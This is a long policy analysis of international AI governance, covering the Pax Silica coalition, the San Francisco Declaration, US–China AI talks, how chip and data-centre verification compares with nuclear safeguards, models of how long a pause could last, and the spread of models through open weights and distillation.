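In August, *US to warn partners they cannot join AI coalition*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, reported that the State Department had drafted a letter in response. The draft warned all 35 signatories of the June statement that they could not combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing," the officials wrote, without naming China. The draft was undated, and Reuters could not establish when the department would send it or whether it might still change. The department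 declined to comment.

Stanciuc (2026), in *US tells 35 countries to pick a side on AI*, sees the letter as an attempt to make up for the lack of binding commitments. Exclusion would be the coalition's first penalty, and it would punish a country for joining China's organisation rather than for anything it sold or built. A member that stayed out of that organisation could let restricted chips pass through its ports to China without breaching the draft's condition.

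The threat of expulsion is also weaker when a country has less to lose. Japan would lose little in investment or shipping but would not want to damage its alliance with the United States. Kazakhstan has no such alliance and borders China. The coalition wants Kazakhstan's minerals at least as much as Kazakhstan wants the coalition's investment. If Washington expelled Kazakhstan, the other members would lose a supplier that could reduce their dependence on Chinese minerals.

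### The San Francisco Declaration

On 15 November 2026 Helberg gathered a smaller group in San Francisco. Ten countries signed the resulting declaration: the original seven, India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. India has been trying for years to join the Nuclear Suppliers Group, but it is part of Pax Silica's inner circle.

The signatories agreed on two kinds of assets to protect, according to a State Department release summarised in Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026). The first is sensitive technologies, meaning goods, software, materials, knowledge and manufacturing capabilities that could give a hostile actor a significant military or intelligence advantage or undue economic leverage. The second is critical infrastructure, which includes ports, communications, energy networks and the digital platforms that coordinate them. The department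 called this "a common baseline and a path to act on it".

The path consists of five proposed working groups:

- policy frameworks that favour innovation
- adoption of AI across the main sectors of the economy
- cooperation along the supply chain
- "safe harbours" and hubs for supply chain security
- security and resilience of AI

Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) notes that the declaration imposes no immediate trade restrictions. The declaration is also too broad to serve as a control list. A licensing officer can check an inverter against the nuclear suppliers' dual-use list and reach a decision, but almost every part of a modern economy could fall under one of the two definitions. The Zangger Committee needed three years to turn one phrase in the NPT into a list of equipment, so a year-old coalition could still produce a list of its own. Of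 the five groups, the last three could plausibly do that work, while the first two are about spreading AI faster.

Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were due to sign within days, according to 金融界's *美国等10国签署《持久繁荣安全基础旧金山宣言》* (2026), a report on a Chinese financial site. On 3 December, Bureaucracy Times still listed ten signatories. The Dutch signature would matter most because of ASML. It would come while the Dutch government was fighting American attempts to pass laws controlling ASML's sales.

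### Is it a serious club?

Bean reports the usual criticisms that Pax Silica is non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States, and that its membership is inconsistent because it leaves out Canada and Mexico. His first assessment, in December 2025, was harsher than his later one. Officials and experts had told him privately that preparations for the launch were extremely rushed, and the governments announced no projects. In the same week, the United States said it would let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China, which Bean thought was inconsistent with the stakes described at the summit. He also doubted that partners trusted Washington to stay the course, because its tariffs kept changing and a chip factory or mine needs five to ten years of predictable conditions.

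By the summer Bean had become a defender of the coalition. He argued that it was still the best-placed international forum for advancing American technological leadership, a goal both American parties share. Its looseness also had advantages, because Washington can add to the common declaration a separate deal with each partner based on what that partner has, such as minerals, factories or capital. At the June summit, Deputy Secretary of State Christopher Landau made a related argument that no country controls every part of the supply chain and that trusted partners together are stronger than any centrally planned economy (Focus Taiwan, 2026).

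The defence is reasonable but limited. Wassenaar includes Russia, and Chip 4 achieved little, so Washington had no better forum that also included India, the Gulf states and the EU. CoCom was informal too, but it had common lists and a way for one member to object to another's sale. Pax Silica does not yet have either. Bean himself found few tangible results by the summer and wanted investment announcements, mineral purchase agreements or money from Congress by the coalition's first anniversary in December 2026. Pax Silica may be useful for bringing governments together to look for projects, but it cannot yet function as a supplier group.

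### China's rival organisation

Xi Jinping launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in July 2026, a year after his premier, Li Qiang, proposed it in Shanghai. He used it to promote Chinese open-weight models as an alternative to dependence on American systems. The offer is attractive to countries subject to US chip licensing. But open-weight models give China less leverage than supplying chips would, because China cannot take back a model that a country has already copied.

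Chinese officials' objections to Pax Silica resemble the old complaints about the nuclear suppliers. On 16 November Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokeswoman, called AI the common wealth of humanity and opposed closed, exclusive groupings and divisions along ideological lines. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), a commentary in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, argues that AI depends on open-source work, an international division of labour and diverse markets. It concludes that excluding China will raise costs for the members' own companies and slow innovation.

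The point about costs is sound, and American and Dutch toolmakers say much the same. The appeal to openness is harder to accept from a government that has required licenses to export gallium and rare earths and has cut off chosen customers. Reuters also reported in August that Beijing was weighing restrictions on foreign access to some of its leading AI models, which would limit access to the technology that China now offers to share.

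### The Trump–Xi meetings

While their diplomats recruited members for rival groups, Presidents Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen on 19 November. At the three-day September summit, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Analysts saw no major breakthrough but thought the new working groups could keep disputes from escalating.

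A channel for reporting incidents is useful even between governments that distrust each other. If an AI agent from one country broke into computers in the other, its officials could use the channel to explain that nobody had ordered an attack. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, when they agreed on little else. But a hotline does not limit what either side builds, and it depends on each government reporting honestly.

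After the Shenzhen meeting, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The agreement he described goes further than a 2024 statement by Presidents Biden and Xi, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. It leaves open how either country could check the other and how much involvement is enough, such as whether a commander could approve a machine's list of targets in a few seconds.

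Bessent said that competition between the two countries would not affect this agreement. He also argued that the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks was for American laboratories to keep their lead. Earlier in November, Trump said he did not mind guardrails on AI as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, Reuters reported. On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg. These positions leave room for minimum guardrails between the two governments but very little for a worldwide regime with inspectors.

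Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, describes Trump and Xi holding hands and embracing while their disagreements over AI chips and export controls stayed unresolved. Their trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027. George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group told Ng that it was easier to show results on farm trade than on AI and semiconductors.

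### The contrast with 1968

The United States and its main rival, the Soviet Union, wrote most of the NPT together, so the club included both of them from the start. They jointly chaired the disarmament committee in Geneva, and in August 1967 they submitted identical drafts, with the article on inspections left blank because they had not yet agreed on it. To get that far, the United States had given up plans for a shared NATO nuclear force that would have included West Germany, and the Soviet Union had accepted that American weapons would stay on West German soil.

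Today's powers still treat nuclear weapons this way. On the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, they and Vladimir Putin signed a short joint declaration, which appears in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026). The three presidents promised to discuss how to reduce nuclear risks and prevent proliferation. None of the declaration's four points mentions AI.

The United States and the Soviet Union could also accept the NPT more easily than the United States and China could accept a treaty on advanced AI, because the NPT let the two superpowers keep their own weapons. The United States and China are the leading developers of AI, so a limit on the most powerful models would restrict them first. An agreement to keep dangerous models away from criminals and smaller states would be closer to the NPT. Both governments may come to want this, especially if Beijing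 does restrict access to its best models, but China's current offer to other countries depends on models that anyone can copy.

### Does a coalition against China help or hinder?

The argument that Pax Silica hinders the talks starts from the Baruch Plan. Soviet leaders suspected that the United States wanted to make its lead permanent, and Chinese leaders have better grounds for the same suspicion. American officials say openly that they want to stay ahead, and Reuters describes the August letter as meant to starve China of resources in the race. A Chinese negotiator asked to accept inspectors in data centres will wonder whether they are there to check for dangerous training or to find the next choke point. The letter would also discourage countries such as Kazakhstan from belonging to both groups, although they could carry proposals between the two sides. Each year of exclusion gives China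 more reason to replace what it cannot buy. Bessent said that Chinese buyers had placed few orders for the H200 as China tried to build its own chips. If China stops wanting American chips, offering them will lose its value in negotiations.

Supporters of the coalition can answer that China has little reason to negotiate for computing power it can get without making concessions. A shortage that holds back its AI companies gives it a reason to bargain, and a united coalition can stop it from turning to a less demanding seller. The rare-earth dispute of 2025 supports the argument that restricting supply can win concessions, though in that case China applied the pressure, and the dispute ended with Washington suspending one of its own export rules.

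The events of November 2026 also suggest that talks remain possible under pressure. Ten governments signed the San Francisco Declaration on a Sunday, the United States restricted remote access to chips the next day, and Trump and Xi still reached their understanding on military AI that Thursday. But neither had to give up much for it, so it is weak evidence that they could agree on inspections or limits under the same pressure.

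Cold War history suggests that a country can be excluded from one club by its rivals and still join them in another. CoCom's embargo on the Soviet Union stayed in force throughout the NPT negotiations and after the Soviet Union joined the nuclear suppliers in 1975. But by the 1960s the Soviet Union had its own bombs and nuclear industry, so the embargo did not threaten its standing as a nuclear power. China, by contrast, develops strong AI models with a small share of the world's computing power, and the coalition withholds the chips that would determine how far it can go. Any AI agreement that works through chips would have to deal with those restrictions.

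To give China a reason to bargain, the coalition's members need to agree on what they would offer and what they would want in return. The Pax Silica Declaration contains no terms on which China could join or regain access. When the United States reopened sales of the H200, it did not ask the Chinese government for any commitment on AI safety.

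## How computing power differs from nuclear material

If governments agreed to limit advanced AI, each would want to check that the others complied. Most proposals for doing this borrow their methods from nuclear inspection. In an appendix, Sastry and colleagues compare computing power with uranium. Miners extract ore, mills turn it into a concentrate called yellowcake, and centrifuges enrich the uranium to a low or high level. Similarly, factories turn raw materials into chips, and developers use them to train models of lesser or greater ability. Both processes are slow and expensive, and their products have both peaceful and harmful uses.

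The steps do not correspond exactly, as Sastry and colleagues acknowledge. A chip is more like a centrifuge than like uranium, and a data centre is more like an enrichment plant. This matters to inspectors because chips can be reused. A state that puts 25 kg of uranium-235 into a bomb has to enrich more to make a second one, but chips that finish one training run can start another the next day. Inspectors who knew where every chip was would still have to find out what it had been used for.

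### Chips and fissile material compared

Fissile material can sustain a nuclear chain reaction. The kinds that matter for weapons are highly enriched uranium and separated plutonium.

| Property | Weapons-usable fissile material | Advanced AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Scarcity | Comes only from enrichment or from reactor fuel | Millions of new chips a year |
| Producers | Several states; many firms make the equipment | One to three firms at the narrowest steps |
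| Detectability | Radiation and stray particles | Power and heat, when many run together |
| Shelf life | Thousands of years or more | Several years |
| Remote use | Impossible | Routine |
| Civilian demand | Small | Very large |
| Amount that matters | 25 kg of uranium-235 or 8 kg of plutonium | Falls as training methods improve |

The small number of producers is the best argument for controlling chips. Sastry and colleagues cite a count of 6 to 59 manufacturers for each dual-use good on the nuclear suppliers' list, whereas only one company performs some steps in chipmaking. In 2023 fewer than two dozen factories could make chips more advanced than the 14-nanometre generation, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. Sastry and colleagues also estimate that AI chips made up less than 1 per cent of high-end chips and about one in 400,000 of all chips in 2022, so controls on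 them could leave phones and laptops unaffected.

Chips are harder to detect than nuclear material. Border officials can pick up the radiation from nuclear material, and enrichment leaves particles that inspectors can collect years later. A crate of AI servers gives off no comparable signal in storage or on a ship. Chips are easier to detect when they are running, because they draw power and produce heat. Nvidia rates the H100 at up to 700 watts, so 100,000 of them can draw 70 megawatts before counting cooling and other equipment. A site of that size is hard to miss, but a few hundred chips in an office basement could easily go unnoticed.

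Few civilian users need highly enriched uranium, so an inspector who finds 25 kg of it somewhere unexpected has strong reason to suspect a weapons programme. The purpose of computer chips is harder to infer, because the same rack can train a language model, search for new drugs or forecast the weather. Private companies own most of the chips, a difference that critics in Hatz's review emphasise, and the person using them may be a customer in another country.

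Plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,000 years, while chips fail or become outdated within several years. This seems to help inspectors, because hidden chips fall further behind new hardware each year. But better training methods also let the owner do more with them.

### Why the amount that matters keeps moving

The physics of a chain reaction limits how little material a bomb can contain, and the IAEA has used much the same significant quantities for decades. Nothing similar fixes the number of chips that a dangerous model requires. If the number needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor g each year, then after t years it is

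N(t) = N₀ / gᵗ

where N₀ is the number needed at the start. With g = 3, a task that needs 10,000 chips today needs about 3,300 after one year, 1,100 after two and 120 after four. After two years and four months it would fit under the American limit on remote access to chips, which corresponds to 758 H100s.

The value of 3 is an assumption for this example, and the result depends heavily on it. With g = 2 the task would need 2,500 chips after two years, and with g = 5 it would need 400. Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. Setting g = 13 would reduce the requirement to only 59 chips after two years, but that figure does not belong in this formula. It measures the price of getting answers from finished models, which can also fall because chips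 get cheaper or because companies run smaller models.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that the computing power used in leading training runs has doubled about every six months, so the newest models soon exceed any fixed legal limit several times over. Developers can also reproduce the abilities that first worried regulators without reaching the limit. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Some researchers want to raise that figure to 10²⁶, which would keep the law focused on the largest developers but let more models with the older abilities avoid those duties.

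A single threshold for training computation cannot cover every danger. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required reports on training runs above 10²⁶ operations but set the threshold a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Counting training operations also misses later gains, because a developer can often improve a finished model's results by giving it more computing time for each answer.

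Sastry and colleagues recommend that regulators review such limits at least once a year. Reviewing them that often would be hard in a treaty. The Wassenaar Arrangement can take up to three years to add an item to its lists, and with g = 3 the number of chips needed for a fixed capability would fall by a factor of 27 in that time. Sastry and colleagues accept that compute controls may delay the spread of an ability rather than prevent it, and argue that societies should use the delay to build defences.

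### One per cent of ten million chips

Suppose an agreement covers 10 million chips, about as many as Nvidia would make in 20 months at its 2026 rate. If inspectors can account for 99 per cent of them, 100,000 are missing. Sastry and colleagues put an H100's speed at 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second and assume that a training run achieves 30 per cent of it. If the missing chips are H100s, they can together perform

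100,000 × 990 × 10¹² × 0.3 ≈ 3 × 10¹⁹ operations a second

10²⁶ / (3 × 10¹⁹) ≈ 3.4 million seconds, or 39 days

The missing chips would need 39 days to complete a training run as large as the limit in the 2023 executive order, and about eight days to match the estimated computation used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. They would also provide more computing power than Epoch AI's central estimate for Huawei's data centre at Horinger.

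At a plutonium plant the size of Rokkasho, a measurement error of 1 per cent amounts to ten significant quantities. If 10,000 chips are the amount that matters, 100,000 missing chips are also ten times that amount. But if the amount that matters falls by a factor of three each year (g = 3), the same 100,000 chips would be ninety times that amount after two years, even if nobody diverted any more.

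Counting chips is easier than measuring plutonium in a tank, however. Each chip is a separate object that can carry its own number, so inspectors can check a random sample. If a share p of the chips on a register are missing from their racks, the chance that n checks find at least one gap is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 1 per cent of registered chips are missing, 299 random checks give inspectors a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one gap, whether the register lists one million chips or ten million. For the same chance of detecting 10,000 missing chips out of 10 million, they need about 3,000 checks, and for 1,100 missing chips they need about 27,000. Halving the number of missing chips roughly doubles the checks needed. In practice inspectors would need more checks, because a single missing chip may have broken. Sampling the register also cannot reveal chips that nobody registered.

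### How inspectors could follow the chips

A chip register would record each chip at the factory and every later sale, move and disposal. Serial numbers are easy to forge, so researchers are studying ways to identify a chip by tiny manufacturing variations that would work like a fingerprint. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* considers a register achievable with ordinary engineering because few factories would have to take part.

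Inspectors could check a chip's location by timing its replies. A trusted server sends the chip a coded challenge, and only that chip holds the secret key needed to answer. Light travels about 300 km in a thousandth of a second, so a chip that answers a server in Singapore within two thousandths of a second must be within 300 km of it. A slow answer doesn't show that the chip is farther away, because the network may have caused the delay. One estimate in the review is that several dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. The H100 chip already contains suitable security hardware. The check fails if someone extracts the key and lets another device answer.

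Electricity meters, satellite pictures and infrared images can reveal large sites, but they are poor at showing what happens inside. A data centre that models the climate may look much like one that trains an AI model. The review found no published study of how often these methods raise false alarms. The methods also give only rough counts. For example, the top of Cottier and Bye's range for Horinger was about four times the bottom.

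On-site inspection needs no new technology. Inspectors can compare the chips in the racks with the register and see how the operator has connected them. But visits take a lot of staff time, and the operator can switch the chips to different work as soon as the inspectors leave.

Workload records would fill that gap. Cloud companies already record who uses which chips, for how long and with how much network traffic. Software trained on these records has recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy, but only when nobody was trying to hide it. A customer could also split a job between providers. One analysis says a developer could disguise the training of BLOOM, an open language model from 2022 that took about 5.8 × 10²³ operations to train, as 58 separate jobs of 10²² operations each.

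A stricter method, proof of training, would have the developer save copies of the model's weights at intervals and submit a short digital fingerprint of each. Inspectors would pick a part of the training at random, repeat it on computers both sides trust, and check whether the result matched. Researchers have published such schemes but have not proved them secure or made them practical for the largest training runs.

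Even a perfect record of computing use would not show whether a model was dangerous. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that other experts can repeat, while there is no comparable way to detect harmful AI behaviour before it occurs.

### What works now and what needs new chips

| State in 2026 | Methods |
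|---|---|
| Usable now | Site inspection, cloud companies' records, power monitoring, analysis of customs data |
| Working parts or prototypes | Chip registers, location checks by software, identity checks on cloud customers |
| Still in research | Proof of training, secure hardware that can report on a whole training run |
| Need chips that nobody makes yet | Tamper-resistant operation counters, built-in licences that expire, off-switches |

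These groups largely follow the ratings in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, which assesses twenty methods. The ratings are one researcher's reading of published work, so they may miss secret projects. The review's main finding is that the methods best suited to an international treaty are the least ready, except for site inspection and supply chain controls.

The H100 can already count its own operations, but its designers intended the counters for finding faults, and the owner can access them through the chip's software. One proposed replacement would spread 10,000 small security circuits across the chip. At up to 40,000 transistors each, they would take up about half a per cent of an H100's 80 billion transistors, but nobody has built the circuits or tested them against an attacker with a laboratory.

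The review estimates that leading chip companies would need between 18 months and four years to develop such features, and that it would take four more years for enough of the new chips to come into use. If work had started when the review appeared in April 2026, the new chips would be widespread between late 2031 and 2034. The present concentration of chipmaking would let governments insist on the features, but the review suggests that this concentration could erode by about 2032 on pessimistic assumptions or 2036 on optimistic ones.

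The chips' security does not have to be perfect. A determined government could open a chip and alter its circuits, but doing this to thousands of chips would be impractical. The review therefore recommends the same standard as for the IAEA's seals, which is that tampering should leave evidence. A hidden flaw added at the factory is a greater danger because every chip from that production run would have it.

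Off-switches for chips also face a political objection. The IAEA cannot shut down a reactor remotely, and states that import chips are unlikely to give the countries that make them the power to shut down their data centres. Some designs would require several governments to agree before a shutdown.

### Would governments accept the checks?

In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) argues that, with enough preparation, the foreseeable problems of checking compliance with an AI treaty would be no worse than those governments overcame in nuclear arms control. Baker limits the claim to training on large numbers of specialised chips. Baker did most of the research as a contractor for OpenAI.

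On secrecy, Baker points out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear missile bases were. Under the New START treaty of 2010, inspectors counted the warheads on a missile through a soft cover that hid their design. On cost, Baker's rough calculations suggest that inspecting large data centres would cost about the same as nuclear safeguards or less. The history of nuclear safeguards also suggests that starting small helps inspections gain political acceptance. The first IAEA safeguards covered only research reactors, and governments that would once have rejected short-notice visits later agreed to them.

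The argument depends on researchers developing affordable ways to check chips without exposing the owner's secrets, and on governments setting up a limited inspection system whose powers they can easily extend. Three years later, the most important methods for checking chips this way are still in research. Baker also acknowledges that nuclear inspectors have never had to verify what a piece of software did, which is the task for which AI inspectors would most need a precedent.

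Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, propose a way to avoid depending on any one technology. Their plan covers projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months. It has to show that the activities a state declares follow the rules, and that the state has no undeclared ones. Six largely independent layers would provide the evidence:

1. security features built into the chips
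2. devices that intercept data passing between chips
3. sensors that measure power use and similar signals, combined with partial reruns of the declared work
4. programmes that protect and reward whistleblowers
5. interviews with staff
6. national intelligence

Some versions of the second and third layers could work with existing chips, without waiting for new ones. Baker and colleagues expect that cheats could get around all three technical layers until research advances substantially. The other three layers depend on people and could start much sooner. If each had an independent 50% chance of catching a violation, a cheat would escape all three one time in eight. But a government that frightens whistleblowers into silence can also coach the staff whom inspectors interview, so the real odds of escape would be higher.

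### Auditors inside the companies

A simpler approach would be to have auditors work inside AI companies and do much of the checking themselves. An auditor with access to the code, the computing budget and the engineers could often tell a weather model from a language model in minutes, which may never be possible with a power meter. The auditor could also ask why a large job does not appear in the company's plans. This approach requires no new chips, and it could need only a small number of auditors because few companies train the most powerful models.

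Auditors would be most useful for enforcing a country's own laws, where companies have a legal duty to cooperate and mistakes are more likely than organised deception. They would find it harder to catch a company that was hiding something with its government's help. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a scheme with four levels of AI auditing. The highest level, which its designers do not think is feasible yet, is meant to detect active deception and includes short-notice visits, hardware tests and continuous monitoring.

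Rival governments would also disagree about who the auditors should be. The United States would have little reason to trust a Chinese official's report on a Chinese company, and an American auditor at that company would be well placed to steal its methods. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American and Soviet inspectors each monitored the exits of a missile plant in the other country. Baker notes that the inspectors could not go inside. American and Chinese inspectors might accept a similar arrangement at data centres, but they would lose the inside knowledge that makes auditors useful. They would still need technical evidence that both sides could check.

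### Hidden data centres

Auditors can only check data centres that inspectors know about, and nuclear inspectors have a poor record of finding hidden sites. Baker finds that the IAEA's basic safeguards missed secret facilities in Iran, Libya and Syria, as well as the Iraqi sites. The Additional Protocol has no known major failure, but hardly any state is known to have tried to cheat under it. Even with the protocol, inspectors struggle to show that nothing is hidden. For 2021, the agency was still evaluating whether 60 of the 132 states with both a basic safeguards agreement and the protocol had undeclared material or activities.

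A secret site with 100,000 H100s would need at least 70 megawatts, and a government would have to explain where that power was going. It might hide the demand by putting the site on a military base or next to a factory that already used a lot of electricity. At a site with 10,000 H100s, the chips would draw 7 megawatts. If the number of chips needed fell to 1,100 two years later, those chips would draw less than one megawatt, and satellites would have little chance of identifying the building.

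The chips may not need to be in one building. Newer training methods let distant groups of chips work separately for long periods instead of exchanging data constantly. The groups of chips that trained the model INTELLECT-1 exchanged results only once every 38 minutes. Start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion weights this way over ordinary internet connections. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that it is unclear whether these methods can keep up with the most advanced models.

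Inspectors would have a better chance of catching diverted chips by monitoring the factories that make them. If they knew how many chips each factory made, they could ask where every one had gone, much as the Additional Protocol lets them ask about centrifuge parts. This would require China to open its chip factories, as well as its data centres, to inspectors.

A register also needs an accurate starting count. Chemical traces exposed North Korea's false declaration, but chips carry no such record of their past. Companies have already sold millions of chips, and smugglers have taken many to China. A state could leave such chips out of its first declaration and keep them as a hidden reserve.

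### How long a pause could last

Finding a hidden site helps only if the other side still has time to respond. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models how that time changes during an agreement. In the scenario, two countries, one six months behind the other, stop making their AI models more capable but continue safety research. Either could secretly resume capability work. Meanwhile, the stock of chips keeps growing, doubling total computing power every six months. If the trailing country starts cheating on the first day, it needs 12 months to catch up. If it starts a year into the pause, it needs 8.6 months, and after two years only 5.7, although the gap between the two countries' models has not changed.

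Suppose monitoring of a cheating country produces m findings a month on average. The chance of catching it within w months is 1 − e^(−mw). In Gan's example each country values the agreement at 2.5, undetected cheating at 3.2 and an open race, which resumes if it catches the other cheating, at 1.0. Cheating does not pay if

m ≥ ln[(3.2 − 1.0) / (2.5 − 1.0)] / w ≈ 0.383 / w

As the response time w shrinks, the countries have to pay for more monitoring. Neither will spend more than the 1.5 it gains by avoiding a race. Each unit of m, the number of findings a month, is assumed to cost 27, so a country will pay for at most 0.056 findings a month. The agreement therefore needs a response time of at least 6.9 months, and the available time falls below that in month 19.

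| Assumption | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| Main example | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Cannot start |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Country behind has equal computing power | Cannot start |

Gan chose the payoffs and costs to illustrate the argument, so month 18.9 is not a forecast. Gan also assumes that briefly overtaking a paused rival is decisive, although in the model's main example the original leader reaches the final level of ability first. The general mechanism is more convincing. If computing power keeps growing during a pause, a secret project that starts later can move faster.

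Deterrence in the model is also much weaker than prevention. At the start of the pause, the cheapest monitoring that deters cheating has only a 32 per cent chance of catching a cheat in time, and the average wait for a finding is 31 months, compared with the IAEA's target of one month for highly enriched uranium. A government that feared a catastrophe might insist on a 95 per cent chance of catching a secret project in time. That would take about 0.25 findings a month by Gan's formula, more than four times what either country would pay for.

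Cheaper monitoring and a limit on new chips would both help. The response time in the model shrinks because computing power grows, so a pause that also capped chip production could last longer. Better training methods discovered during the pause would probably shorten it again, and inspectors cannot count those methods as they can count chips leaving a factory.

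## How trained models spread

A trained model is a file of numbers, called weights. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion weights and is one of the largest models anyone can download, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). At one byte per weight, the file would be 2.8 terabytes, small enough to fit on a single hard drive and to download in about six hours over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. Moonshot paid to train the model once, and each copy costs almost nothing to make and works as well as the original.

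Nuclear technology has no close counterpart to the copying of a trained model. A state that gives away plutonium has less of it, and the Khan network's customers still needed thousands of machine parts after they had bought the designs. A supplier that regrets selling a reactor can withhold fuel and equipment, as Canada did after India's nuclear test, but a developer cannot delete other people's copies of a model it has published.

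Models and their abilities spread in four main ways: developers publish weights, rivals train new models on the outputs of existing ones, thieves steal weights, and people publish the methods or take them elsewhere.

### Open-weight release

A company that keeps its model on its own servers can watch for misuse, ban users, repair the safeguards and withdraw the model. It permanently loses these options when it publishes the weights, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, an analysis by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). Users can remove the safeguards and run copies on unmonitored private computers. When AISI tested recent open-weight models on hacking tasks, their safeguards barely interfered.

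Releasing a model's weights is not enough to make it open source. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) checked sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the information about training data that the standard definition of open source requires. A recipient can run and modify such a model but cannot rebuild it from what the developer published.

Nobody can recall a published model, so governments need to know how soon an open-weight model will match today's best closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the time between the release of a model's weights and the earlier date when a closed model on public sale first matched its score on a general index. Epoch AI makes a similar comparison with its own index. The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) runs separate tests, including those in its *Assessment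 of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) and an earlier evaluation summarised in Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* adds an estimate for hacking ability.

| Source | Open-weight model | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | 64 days at release |
| Epoch AI | Best models since January 2026 | General | 4 months on average |
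| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | General | About 6 months |
| Digital Watch | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | About 8 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

The government tests of general ability show longer lags than the public indexes, perhaps because developers can tune a model for well-known public tests. The low end of AISI's range comes from 70 short tasks, on which GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched closed models released four months earlier. The high end comes from simulated company networks, where a model has to carry out a long attack by itself. There, GLM-5.2 got only as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI had measured lags of 6 to 10 months for most of 2025.

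AISI warns that the narrower gap may not last, because two closed models made unusually large advances in hacking in April 2026 and its tests had not yet required open-weight models to match them. A joint test by UK AISI / CAISI (2026) later found Kimi K3 significantly worse than the newest closed models at developing attacks. All these lags are measured between publicly available models, and companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private ones.

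Chinese companies trail American ones in AI overall but lead in open-weight models. Epoch AI finds that American companies have developed every frontier model since 2023, and that Chinese models have followed by an average of seven months, with gaps of four to fourteen months. In early December 2026, the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, had a score that closed models had reached 177 days earlier. The lag for the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days.

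Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reported that open-weight models from Tencent, Xiaomi, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Z.ai held the top five places by weekly use on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers choose among hundreds of models. These developers can switch models easily and may care more about price than other buyers, so the ranking probably overstates China's share of all use. But Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026), judge that the Chinese open-weight models GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks on which Anthropic built its revenue.

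### Distillation

Distillation is training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher, so that it acquires some of the teacher's abilities. The developer collects the teacher's answers to many questions and adjusts the student's weights to minimise

loss = −Σ log p(next word of the teacher's answer)

where p is the probability the student gives to that word. The student does not need the teacher's weights, only its answers.

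DeepSeek showed how well one model's output can train others when it published its R1 model in January 2025. It used about 800,000 examples made with R1 to train smaller models. One of these, with 32 billion weights, scored 72.6 per cent on a mathematics competition, compared with 47 per cent for a model of the same size that DeepSeek trained by trial and error, without R1's answers.

R1 was DeepSeek's own model, but American companies say Chinese rivals have distilled their models without permission. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and about 150,000 to DeepSeek. OpenAI made similar accusations against DeepSeek to a US congressional committee the same month. Anthropic and OpenAI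 both have a commercial interest in making these accusations, and outsiders cannot check the account records behind them.

Even if Anthropic's figures are right, distillation explains only part of the Chinese models' progress. If each exchange contained 2,000 tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes), the 16 million exchanges would amount to 32 billion tokens, about 0.2% of the 14.8 trillion on which DeepSeek trained the base version of V3. A distilled model still needs that earlier, expensive training. Distillation helps most with the later stages, in which a model learns to reason, write software and use tools.

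Distillation may also leave gaps in a model's abilities. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation could explain why Kimi K3, though strong elsewhere, did poorly at the hardest hacking tasks. This is plausible because American companies block many such requests, so a model trained on their models' answers would have few good examples to learn from. But Kimi K3 may simply have had less training in hacking.

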